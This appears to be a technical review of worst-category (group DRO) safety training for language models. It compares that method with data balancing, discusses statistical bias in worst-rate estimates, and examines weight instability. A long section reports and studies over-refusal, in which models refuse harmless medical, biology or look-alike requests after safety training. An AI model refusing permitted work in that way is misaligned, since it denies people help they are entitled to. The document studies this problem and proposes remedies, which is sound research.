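Chen, Han and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 safety examples. They then fine-tuned it on four tasks, with 10% harmful examples in each dataset, and tested it on new harmful instructions. Harmful outputs averaged 24.82% with VAA and 34.51% with standard supervised training. The reduction ranged from 3.4 points on general instructions to 12.9 points on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Average task performance was similar, at 56.77% and 56.23% respectively. Three other defences averaged between 31.28% and 34.76% harmful outputs.

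The groups found with Llama also transferred to Qwen2.5-7B, where using them in VAA reduced harmful outputs from 33.07% to 22.11%, measured after five epochs of later fine-tuning.

The paper tests the components of VAA on SST-2:

| Safety training | Harmful outputs after later fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard supervised training | 32.87 |
| VAA | 20.00 |
| VAA without groups | 26.42 |
| VAA with 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.08 |
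| VAA with inverse-frequency sampling | 28.64 |
| VAA on vulnerable examples only | 29.26 |
| VAA on invulnerable examples only | 33.98 |

The version without groups presumably keeps the perturbation. If so, about half of the 12.9-point improvement comes from the perturbation and half from adding groups. The paper doesn't test group DRO without the perturbation, so the gain from adding groups may depend on combining the two. Group DRO might do less in ordinary safety training.

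Oddly, inverse-frequency sampling did worse than ignoring the groups, possibly because it did not actually balance them. The paper describes setting the sampling probability to the inverse of each group's frequency. That rule draws both groups equally often if it is applied to single examples, but if it is applied to whole groups with an 80/20 split, it would draw the smaller group 80% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence against ordinary balancing.

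The comparisons are also less precise than they look. The paper reports a harmful test set of 1,000 prompts, but most rates in its main comparison are exact fractions of 502 (32.87% is 165 out of 502), so the real number was probably about 500. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval for the 6.4-point benefit of grouping runs from about 1 to 12 points. That interval reflects only the choice of test prompts. The paper does not report results over several training seeds, so the variation between runs is unknown. The 1.1-point worsening from swapping examples between groups is well within the noise.

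VAA is good evidence that a worst-group objective can be part of a better safety method, but its vulnerable group is not a harm category and may mix requests about fraud, self-harm and cybercrime. The results are averages over all harmful prompts. If the test had 14 equally common categories, 13 of them could improve by 10.4 points while the worst did not improve, and the average would still fall by the reported 9.7 points. The test prompts came from BeaverTails, which has harm-category labels, so a breakdown by category was possible.

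### Balancing as a rival

The simplest alternative to group DRO is to give every category equal influence and train on the average loss. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using the image and text benchmarks introduced earlier. They balanced the groups either by drawing from each equally often or by subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. For each method on each dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. The table gives percent accuracy on the worst group.

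| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Balancing matched group DRO within the margin of error on three of the four datasets. The average-loss models also did much better than in 2019, probably in large part because Idrissi and colleagues tuned them more thoroughly. A poorly tuned baseline can make a robust method look far better than it is. Group DRO's advantage over the average-loss models shrank from 28 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7.2 on CelebA.

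Model selection mattered more than the training objective. All the results in the table come from models selected by worst-group validation accuracy. When Idrissi and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for average-loss training and 14.9 for group DRO. Switching from average-loss training to group DRO gained only 7 points on average. A safety team can therefore try selecting checkpoints by performance on the worst harm category before changing the training method.

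Subsampling was seven times faster than group DRO and needed less regularization, so Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first. That advice suits large datasets better than safety data. If a safety dataset has 5,000 examples in ten categories and the smallest category has 50, subsampling keeps only 500 examples. Equal sampling keeps all 5,000 but repeats the rare ones, which can lead to memorization. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, 2024), a study of balancing by class, found that the advantage of repeated sampling and upweighting over unbalanced training could disappear as training continued. Balanced training therefore also needs a carefully chosen stopping point.

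The exception was MultiNLI, where group DRO beat both balancing methods by more than 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that misleading words affect only a small part of this dataset, so balancing overcorrects, while group DRO can adjust its weights to the losses. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* attributes the poor results of upweighting on MultiNLI to noisy examples in the minority groups. On image tasks, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected more than retraining a model's last layer on a small set with extra minority examples, though group DRO took longer to train.

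Harm categories may resemble MultiNLI more than the other datasets, though no experiment has shown this. The categories can differ in difficulty as well as size, and balancing corrects only for size.

### Later comparisons on language models

More recent tests on language models also favour balancing, though most use small classifiers. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a filter that blocks harmful requests to image generators. Many such filters make more mistakes on prompts written in dialects such as Jamaican English. The researchers made 12 groups, one for each combination of six varieties of English with a harmful or harmless label. They then compared ordinary training, equal sampling with the average loss, and equal sampling with the group DRO loss, which separates the effect of the sampling from that of the worst-group objective.

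When 99.5% of the training data was in standard American English, worst-group accuracy averaged 84.58% with ordinary training, 90.79% with equal sampling and 91.50% with group DRO. Equal sampling accounted for most of the gain, but accuracy varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 20 points. Over ten seeds, the 6-point gain from equal sampling is smaller than its standard error of about 8 points, and confirming the 0.7-point difference between equal sampling and group DRO would take thousands of runs.

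This was an extreme case, because the training set had roughly 4,150 prompts and 0.5% left about 21 in dialect, or two for each dialect group. When the dialect share was 1% or more, all three methods exceeded 99% in the worst group. A training set of the same size divided equally among the six varieties reached 99.95% with ordinary training. Varied new examples thus fixed a problem that reweighting two examples per group did not fix reliably. Such examples are hard to collect for rare dialects, as Kim and colleagues point out, but writing more requests in a neglected harm category is usually feasible.

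In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) compared inverse-frequency weighting with group DRO on online comments, grouped by the identity they mention. Classifiers often mistake harmless comments about a minority for toxic ones, so Surana measured how reliably each model scored such comments below toxic comments that mention no identity. Both methods improved on average-loss training for all eight identities, and inverse-frequency weighting did best for seven. But both methods became worse at recognizing toxic comments that mention an identity. Group DRO declined less on this measure, so neither method was clearly better overall.

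Group DRO also made the model's confidence much less reliable. With average-loss training, discarding the 30% of predictions with the lowest confidence reduced the error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. With group DRO, discarding low-confidence predictions raised the error rate. This unreliability would matter to a company that sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. Surana calculated the intervals by resampling test comments, so they do not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

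Only one of these comparisons balances actual harm categories. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus safety examples drawn either at random or equally from every category. With 150 safety examples, balancing reduced the average harm score (on a scale from 0 to 4) from 1.48 to 1.32. With 500, both methods scored 0.64. Increasing the number of random examples from 150 to 250 made a bigger difference, lowering the score by 0.53. These scores are averages over categories, so they do not show whether the worst category improved.

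Equal sampling is also hard to beat when developers choose the mix of text for pretraining. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu et al., 2024) tested several existing methods that learn how much to use of each source, such as books or computer code. One of them, DoReMi, uses a form of group DRO that favours sources on which the model lags furthest behind a reference model. None consistently beat equal sampling. But the test measured average prediction error across sources, which group DRO is not designed to minimize.

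### Why the worst observed rate is too high

Luck alone can make one category look bad in a small test, as the first section showed, so the worst observed rate is biased upward. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 10% in each of 19 harm categories. The worst category in a test will then look much worse than 10%, especially if there are few prompts:

| Prompts per category | Average worst observed rate |
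|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 200 | 14% |
| 500 | 12.5% |

Fifty prompts per category is a common size. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced CatQA, a test set with 50 questions in each of 11 categories. If a model's true failure rate were 10% in every category, sampling noise would raise its worst observed rate to about 17%. With 44 categories of ten prompts each, as in SORRY-Bench, the worst observed rate would be about 35%.

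*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found the same upward bias in every common measure of group differences it examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups. In its simulations, dividing a fixed number of examples among more groups increased the bias. A finer taxonomy can therefore make a model look more uneven even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

This bias can hide the benefit of worst-category training. The model above fails 10% of the time in every category. Another model might fail 18% of the time in one category and 4% in each of the other 18. With 50 prompts per category, the worst measured rate will average about 18% for both models, even though the first model's true worst rate is 8 points lower. The first model has 19 equally bad categories, so there are 19 chances for an unlucky result. The second model's worst category is so much worse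 than the others that they rarely exceed it by chance.

Splitting the test prompts in half is a simple way to avoid overstating the worst rate. The developer uses one half to identify the worst category and the other half to measure its failure rate. For the even model, the second measurement averages 10%, because chance variation in the first half doesn't affect the second. The estimate can be too low if the developer picks the wrong category, but on average it can't exceed the true worst rate.

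### Intervals for the worst category

The usual error bars are also too narrow for small tests, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed with simulated test results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The standard formula assumes the measured rate follows a bell curve. If a model has no failures on 50 prompts, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with Bayesian methods, runs from 0% to about 7%.

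A category with nine failures in 50 prompts has a 95% Wilson interval of about 10% to 31%. That interval is appropriate if the category was chosen in advance, but not if it was chosen because it had the highest failure rate among 19 categories. A simple correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error among all 19 intervals, which widens this one to about 7% to 39%. The interval for the highest true failure rate then runs from the highest of the 19 lower limits to the highest of the 19 upper limits. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) develops bounds that hold for all groups at once and account for group size, so a few small groups do not make the bounds too wide for the others.

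Another common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new test sets from the existing results and recalculates the statistic. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical prediction, finds the worst patient group in every resample and compares each method with average-loss training on the same resamples, which removes some of the noise from the comparison. But the bootstrap does not remove the bias in a maximum and can make it worse, because resampling adds noise to rates that are already noisy. For the even model with 50 prompts per category, the resampled maximum would average more than 20%.

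Lum and colleagues showed how serious this can be for another measure, the variance of performance across groups. When all groups truly performed equally, none of 1,000 ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the correct value, zero. A correction that subtracts both sources of noise raised coverage to at least 93% in all their simulations. The correction is useful for measuring how much a model's performance varies across groups, but it does not estimate the worst category's failure rate.

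### A fair comparison

A sound experiment would compare at least three versions of the same model: one trained on the average loss, one trained on the average loss with equal sampling, and one trained with equal sampling and group DRO. The difference between the last two would show what the worst-category objective adds. For a fourth version, the experimenters could put the same effort into new examples for weak categories. If the method also includes something like VAA's perturbation, they should test each version with and without it.

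Each version should get the same computing budget and the same number of tuning attempts. VAA needs about 1.5 times as many gradient calculations as standard training, plus the trial run, so a standard model should train for longer if that helps it. The experimenters should select every version's checkpoint by its worst-category performance on validation data. Otherwise, the comparison may measure the benefit of better checkpoint selection instead of the benefit of group DRO.

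The final test needs prompts that played no part in training or selection. Paraphrases of one request should all fall on the same side of the split, as in the dialect experiment of Kim and colleagues, or the test will reward memorization. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18% to 10% in a category chosen in advance requires about 290 prompts per model, or roughly 5,500 per model for 19 categories. Using the same prompts for both models usually makes the comparison more precise.

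Experimenters also need to train with several seeds and decide how to combine the results. Suppose that in each of three runs, a different category has a 30% failure rate and all the others have 5%. Averaging each category over the runs first gives a worst rate of about 13%. But a developer deploys only one of these models, and each fails 30% of the time in one category. Experimenters should therefore calculate the worst rate for each run and then average those rates, with an interval that reflects both the choice of prompts and the variation between runs.

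### The answer for refusal and for safe action

For refusal, worst-category training can probably beat plain average-loss training when some harm categories are rare or difficult, but nobody has shown that group DRO beats balanced sampling. VAA reduced harmful outputs on average, and Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap between categories with Cat-DPO, but neither result establishes that group DRO lowers the failure rate of the worst category. Developers should first balance the categories, select checkpoints by the worst category and write new examples where the model is weak. Group DRO is worth trying if one category still lags. Sometimes ordinary fine-tuning will leave little to gain. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, it left room for improvement mainly on requests to harm robots or property.

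Nobody appears to have compared worst-category and average-loss training on agents, so it is still unknown which leads to safer actions. The refusal results are a poor substitute because VAA and the balancing experiments scored only text or classifications.

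## Does it make the model refuse too much?

A worst-category objective does nothing to prevent over-refusal if every group contains only harmful prompts. Suppose the groups are fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, and the target answer is always a refusal. A model that refuses every request, even one for a pancake recipe, has a loss near zero in all three groups, just like a model that refuses only harmful requests.

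Average-loss training on harmful prompts alone also fails to penalize refusals of harmless requests, but developers often mix in ordinary instructions, which count toward the average. If a developer then switches to the maximum loss over harm categories, instructions that belong to no category drop out of the objective. The switch can unintentionally remove the main protection against over-refusal.

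No published experiment appears to have measured over-refusal under group DRO on harm categories. The evidence below comes from other safety training, which treats all harmful prompts as one group.

### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Harmful prompts share most of their words with harmless ones, and a model can learn to refuse prompts because of those shared words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 on harmful prompts paired with refusals. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each training prompt, removing the harmful intent and keeping everything else. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. The model refused 3.6% of these rewrites before training and 100% after. It also refused 96% of much vaguer versions, such as a request to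 discuss how to obtain office documents safely. Adding benign examples to the training, with four times the loss coefficient of the harmful ones, lowered refusals of the close rewrites only to 71%.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trace the effect to the gradients. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from different harmful prompts point in similar directions, so their effects add up. They also resemble the gradient for refusing a harmless look-alike more than the gradient for answering it. Let m be the log-probability of refusing a particular harmless prompt minus the log-probability of the helpful answer. A small training step of size η on harmful data changes m by about

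η × ⟨ g_refuse − g_answer, g_harm ⟩,

where each g is the gradient of a loss and the angle brackets are an inner product, which is larger when two gradients point the same way. When the harmful gradient aligns better with refusing, m rises.

Under group DRO, g_harm is the weighted sum of the category gradients, so each category's effect on m is proportional to its weight. If the weight on self-harm rises from 0.1 to 0.6, its push on nearby harmless prompts becomes six times as strong. Medical questions are clearly at risk. *CLINIC* (2025), a set of tests for medical language models, checks for this kind of refusal with phrases such as "management of suicidal ideation". Self-harm examples probably push hardest on medical questions, since Xue and colleagues found fewer refusals as the rewrites became less similar to the training prompts, but nobody has measured this.

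Lowering the weight on all harmful data reduces over-refusal only slightly and makes the model less safe. When Chen, Hao and colleagues halved that weight, compliance with the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult over-refusal test, rose from 66.0% to 68.6%. The share of safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful prompts, fell from 96% to 86%.

### Benign groups need a common scale

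A developer can put harmless prompts in a separate group, with helpful answers as the targets, so that a model that refuses everything has a large loss on that group. But taking the maximum over groups only makes sense if their losses are comparable, and losses on refusals and helpful answers usually are not. A model can reach a very low loss on stock refusals, but a helpful answer can take many forms, so even an excellent model has a fairly high loss on the particular answer in the dataset.

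In the table below, the "gap" is a group's current loss minus the lowest loss the model could reach on that group. The last two columns give the category weights after ten exponentiated gradient updates with η_q = 0.5, starting from equal weights and holding the losses fixed.

| Group | Loss | Lowest reachable loss | Gap | Weight using losses | Weight using gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
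| Self-harm | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Benign | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

If the objective weights groups by raw loss, nearly all the weight goes to the benign group, where the model has almost nothing left to learn, and safety training practically stops. Weighting by the gap between each group's current loss and its lowest reachable loss puts most of the weight on cybercrime instead. A developer can estimate the lowest reachable loss by training a reference model on each group separately.

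Subtraction may not be enough if losses in one group vary over a much wider range than in another. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) solves a similar problem for risk scores computed from a model's internal states. For each harm category, it uses held-out safe and unsafe examples to set a boundary, then rescales the score to be zero below the boundary and rise linearly to one above it. A group-robust objective could rescale each group's loss similarly, with zero at the lowest reachable loss and one at the starting model's loss.

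Failure rates in reinforcement learning already lie between 0 and 1, but equal rates may not be equally serious. Suppose a developer will tolerate unsafe answers to 1% of cybercrime prompts and refusals of 5% of harmless prompts, and the current rates are 2% and 6%. Training on the category with the highest rate would target over-refusal. Dividing each rate by its limit gives 2.0 for cybercrime and 1.2 for over-refusal, so training would target cybercrime instead.

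### Look-alikes for each harm category

A benign group of general prompts can miss over-refusal, because a model can answer recipe questions perfectly while refusing harmless questions about medication. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca with 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful training prompts. The table shows results, in percent, for the uncensored Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning.

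| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Refusals on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmful requests answered on SORRY-Bench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The rewrites prevented most of the damage to mathematics performance, but over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard remained far above its starting level, and the model answered more harmful requests than it did with Alpaca. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, a crude method. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% when measured by matching refusal phrases and 20.9% when measured by model judges. An error of that size cannot explain a drop from 96% to 1%.

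The look-alikes have to closely resemble the prompts they imitate. When Xue and colleagues trained on the vaguest rewrites instead, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21% to 60%, while the rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 4.2%.

For a worst-category objective, each harm category should have its own harmless look-alike prompts. These can form separate groups, which doubles the number of groups, or share a group with the harmful prompts. In a shared group, extra weight on cybercrime also increases the influence of harmless security questions. But averaging the two halves of a group can hide a bad result on one of them. A category with a gap of 0.40 on harmful prompts and zero on look-alikes averages 0.20, so it would seem better than one with 0.25 on both.

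Ordinary fine-tuning on look-alikes can substantially reduce over-refusal by itself. Chen, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes. Compliance on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 26.5% to 66.0%, although some of the training look-alikes came from that benchmark. Results on JailbreakBench did not change. Their method, GOAL, reached 77.0% on OR-Bench-Hard. It removes from each look-alike's gradient the directions that dominate the harmful gradients, and it also trains the model to represent look-alikes and harmful prompts differently. On the newer Qwen3-8B, GOAL and ordinary fine-tuning had almost the same compliance on OR-Bench-Hard, at 86.1% and 86.0%.

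### Anchors and floors

Another remedy is to penalize the model for drifting from its original behaviour on benign prompts. The objective becomes

max over g of L_g(π) + λ × D(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the original model and D is the average KL divergence on benign prompts, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Because the penalty sits outside the maximum, the adversary cannot take its weight away. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) uses such an anchor to keep a model from collapsing into refusal. *Safety for Whom? Boundary-Aware Self-Distillation for Controlled LLM Safety Refusal* applies one to harmless political prompts, and it defines the boundary of refusal by pairs of prompts that share a topic but differ in intent.

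An anchor also preserves the original model's mistakes. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with only about a quarter of OR-Bench-Hard prompts before further training, so anchoring it on those prompts would keep most of the needless refusals. Developers should write helpful answers for such prompts and leave the prompts out of the penalty.

A floor on helpfulness is stricter, and it reverses the constraint in Safe RLHF. A worst-category method minimizes the largest failure rate F_g, subject to H(π) ≥ h, where H is the share of harmless prompts the model answers helpfully. The constraint has a multiplier that rises while H is below h, like the multipliers on unsafe answers described earlier. Helpfulness therefore gains weight until the model meets the floor, if it can, which avoids the need for a common scale. Each category needs its own floor, however. If look-alikes for self-harm make up 5% of the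 harmless prompts, a model could refuse all of them and still meet an overall floor of 95%.

### Separate rewards in GRPO

The October 2026 study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues combines an anchor with different rewards for harmful and benign prompts. A reward model scores each response for safety, utility and honesty. On harmful prompts, the reward is the safety score alone. On benign prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the mean of all three scores. For example, if a refusal of a harmless question scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.7 for honesty, its reward is 0.6. A helpful answer that scores 0.9 on all three gets a reward of 0.9, even though its safety score is lower than the refusal's. The anchor is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and it applies only to benign prompts.

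The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The full method, Beacon, also includes the written safe answers and the selection of high-contrast attempts.

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: GRPO | Harmful: Beacon | Over-refusal: original | Over-refusal: GRPO | Over-refusal: Beacon |
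|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 | 33.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 20.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 | 30.8 | 21.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 | 13.0 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

Plain GRPO made the last model much safer but also made it refuse a quarter of the harmless prompts. Beacon reduced both problems, although GRPO did slightly better on HarmBench, where 18.8% of its responses were harmful, compared with 20.9% for Beacon. Refusing more did not guarantee safety. The four models trained with DirectRefusal, a supervised baseline, refused 32% to 50% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful responses to 24% to 52% of the HarmBench prompts.

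The safeguards for benign prompts mattered most once the safety signal was strong. With safe answers and selected attempts but neither safeguard, Qwen3-8B refused 14.4% of the harmless prompts. Separate rewards alone lowered this to 6.6%, the anchor alone to 7.8%, and both together to 1.2%. (The paper's average error of 2.4% for the version without safeguards seems to leave over-refusal out, since 14.4% on one of four tests would add 3.6 points by itself.)

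The "category-aware" rewards from Chen, Zhang and colleagues use two categories, harmful and benign. Their method doesn't take a maximum over kinds of harm, but a developer could add one to the harmful part and leave the benign reward and the anchor outside it.

### One margin for every harm

*SafeDPO* (ICLR 2026) shows the trade-off when one safety margin applies to every pair of safe and unsafe answers. The paper tests the method on XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, and partial refusals counted as refusals.

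| Method | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Safe answers to harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| DPO on harmlessness preferences | 4.0 | 81.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| SACPO | 2.4 | 86.0 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100.0 |

SafeDPO gave 28 fewer unsafe answers than SACPO, which trains for helpfulness first and safety afterwards, but it refused 25 more harmless prompts. In theory, SafeDPO's objective should not cause these extra refusals, because a helpful answer to a harmless question is safe and keeps its full reward. The paper suggests that the model becomes cautious when harmless prompts resemble unsafe ones.

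The margin may not be the main cause of the extra caution. SafeDPO was very safe on its main test set even with a margin of zero, because it also swaps or drops pairs in which the preferred answer is unsafe. The XSTest comparison includes only one version of SafeDPO, so it cannot separate the two effects. If the margin does matter, using a separate margin for each harm category, as Cat-DPO does, could limit the extra caution to the categories that need it.

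### Over-refusal by category

No group-robust safety study appears to report over-refusal by harm category. A benchmark listing for Cat-DPO, Yang and colleagues' method, gives only an overall XSTest compliance score of 77.5.

Over-refusal is also uneven across subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), language models refused 20% of legitimate biology research requests, and three models refused more than half. *HealMed* (2026) found that four proprietary models explicitly refused at most 0.44% of ordinary medical questions. The two tests used different sets of models, so the subject may not explain the whole difference. Refusals can also cluster within a subject. Claude Opus 5 refused only 10 of 610 conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), but most of those 10 were questions about psychiatric medication or requests from clinicians about patient care.

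Over-refusal can be measured by category. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless look-alikes in ten categories, whereas XSTest's harmless prompts, if split into ten categories, would leave only 25 in each. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) labels each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. With these labels, a developer could report how often the model complies unsafely with each category's harmful prompts and how often it refuses that category's look-alikes.

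Developers also need to separate the model's own refusals from blocks by other safeguards, because retraining the model on harmless prompts that look harmful would not change what a separate classifier blocks. On OR-Bench-Hard, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

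## Why do the category weights swing or collapse?

Group DRO should shift weight toward the worst category, then away from it once the model improves there. But nearly all the weight can stay on one category for most of a run, jump between categories, or change with random variation between batches. The exponentiated gradient update causes all of these problems. The evidence below comes from speech recognition, reasoning, medical data and toxicity classification, and none of it uses harm categories.

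### Collapse onto one category

Each update multiplies a category's weight by exp(η_q L_g) and rescales. If two categories start with equal weights, the ratio of their weights after many updates is

q_a / q_b = exp( η_q × [ sum over updates of (L_a − L_b) ] ).

The ratio of two categories' weights depends on the total of all past differences in their losses, so a small difference that persists eventually sends nearly all the weight to one category. Suppose nine of ten categories have the same loss and the tenth is 0.1 higher. With a step size of 0.5, the tenth category reaches a weight of 0.95 after about 103 updates. With a step size of 0.01, it takes about 5,100. The number of categories matters much less. With 44 categories instead of ten, it takes about 134 updates at a step size of 0.5.

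For a fixed model, putting all the weight on the worst category is correct, because that maximizes the weighted loss. It becomes harmful when training cannot bring that category's loss down to the level of the others. *CTC-DRO* describes this problem in speech recognition, where the loss grows with the length of a recording. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though the models recognized it better than most of the other languages. Group DRO increased the average error in all 14 combinations of model and data, and increased the worst language's error in seven of them.

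A harm category with long or varied target answers could gain weight in the same way. Subtracting each category's lowest reachable loss, as suggested for benign prompts in the previous section, would prevent this if the developer can estimate that loss well.

### Oscillation between categories

Weights can also swing when training is able to close the gap. Suppose fraud's loss is 0.4 higher than self-harm's, the two start with equal weights, and improving one worsens the other. Assume that each update changes the gap by 0.01 times the difference between the weights. With a step size of 0.5, the losses become equal after about 48 updates. Every update until then increases fraud's weight, which peaks at 0.995. Fraud keeps the larger weight until self-harm's loss is 0.4 higher, and then the cycle reverses.

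With a step size of 0.05, fraud's weight peaks at 0.79, and the losses take roughly 100 updates to become equal. The gap between them still swings from 0.4 in one direction to 0.4 in the other. A smaller step size therefore makes the weights swing much less without necessarily making the losses more stable. Real training usually damps the swings somewhat, because improvements get harder as the loss falls and developers lower the learning rate over time.

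Ramesh and colleagues saw task weights both collapse and oscillate when they trained a model with Multi-Task GRPO on three kinds of reasoning puzzles. With a strict worst-task objective, the worst task's weight quickly rose toward one and stayed there until another task became worse. Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, got almost no weight after the early steps.

The weight update probably made the collapse last longer. It changes a task's log-weight in proportion to the task's current weight, so a task with a weight of 0.01 recovers about a hundred times more slowly than under the exponentiated gradient update with the same step size.

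Training on one task at a time hurts performance even when the switches are planned. In a nine-task test, Ramesh and colleagues trained on the three puzzle families in sequence, for 240 steps each. The best sequential run reached 41.1% accuracy on its worst task, compared with 46.3% for joint training with adaptive weights. The sequentially trained models tended to lose accuracy on the earlier families.

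Oscillation also makes the choice of checkpoint more important. The convergence guarantee from Sagawa and colleagues covers the average of the parameters over the run, which can be close to the solution even while the current parameters keep circling it. The final checkpoint may come right after 50 updates in which self-harm had little weight.

### Noise from small batches

The algorithm measures each category's loss on a few examples, and errors in those measurements add up in the log-weights. Suppose two categories have the same true loss and each batch measures each loss with a random error of about 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the errors alone could easily make one weight nine times the other after 1,000 updates. Extra training on the heavier category limits this drift by lowering that category's loss.

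Rare categories have a more systematic problem, because many implementations update every weight after each batch and count a missing category as having zero loss. Its weight then shrinks during rescaling, since the categories in the batch have positive losses. On average, the update uses a category's true loss multiplied by the share of batches that contain it. A self-harm category with a loss of 1.0 that appears in one batch in ten therefore counts as 0.1, and it loses weight to a fraud category with a loss of 0.2 that appears in every batch.

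*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to diagnosing lung disease from scans. The smallest group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has 5 of the 734 training scans. If batches of eight are drawn at random, only about one in 19 contains a scan from this group, so the group's weight shrinks in the other 18.

A finer taxonomy makes both problems worse, since each batch contains fewer examples per category and is missing more categories. The developer can carry forward the last measured loss of a missing category, or wait to update the category weights until every category has appeared. CTC-DRO uses the second approach, and averages the losses of any group that appears more than once before the update.

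### When the sampling correction backfires

VAA draws each category in proportion to its weight and divides the loss by that weight. The update is correct on average, but a single draw can have a very large effect.

Suppose the algorithm draws a category with a weight of 0.01, its loss is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The corrected loss is 1 / 0.01 = 100, so the weight is multiplied by exp(0.1 × 100) = exp(10), or about 22,026. It rises from 0.01 to about 220 before rescaling. The other categories still have a total of 0.99, so the new weight is

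220 / (220 + 0.99) ≈ 0.996.

One example has moved nearly all the weight to its category, whether or not that category is the worst. The other categories now share 0.004 of the weight. When the algorithm eventually draws one of them, it divides that category's loss by an even smaller number, which moves nearly all the weight to that category.

The first jump is larger when there are more categories, because each starts with a smaller weight. When all categories start with equal weight, drawing a category once raises its weight from 0.10 to 0.23 with ten categories, and from 0.02 to 0.65 with 44, given the same loss and step size.

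A smaller step size helps. At 0.001, the draw in the example would raise the weight only from 0.010 to 0.011. But a step size small enough for the rarest category may be too small for the others. Drawing every category equally often is simpler. The correction is then the same for all of them, so the developer can leave it out and use the weights only to scale the model's gradient.

In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) draw examples from the whole pool and correct for group size only in the model update. They set the group weights from running averages of the losses. An example from a rare group can still cause a large model update, but its correction factor is never exponentiated.

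### STaR-DRO

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) combines several remedies and compares the result with standard group DRO on language models. The task is structured prediction, not safety. The model reads messages between patients and clinicians, assigns each relevant passage one of nine codes (such as shared decision-making) and a more specific sub-code, and quotes the supporting text. The training data has 1,268 sentences. Each batch has three examples, so many of the nine codes are missing from most batches.

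The table gives F1 scores for codes and sub-codes. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.

| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 79.24 / 67.78 | 80.02 / 68.68 | 81.47 / 69.30 |
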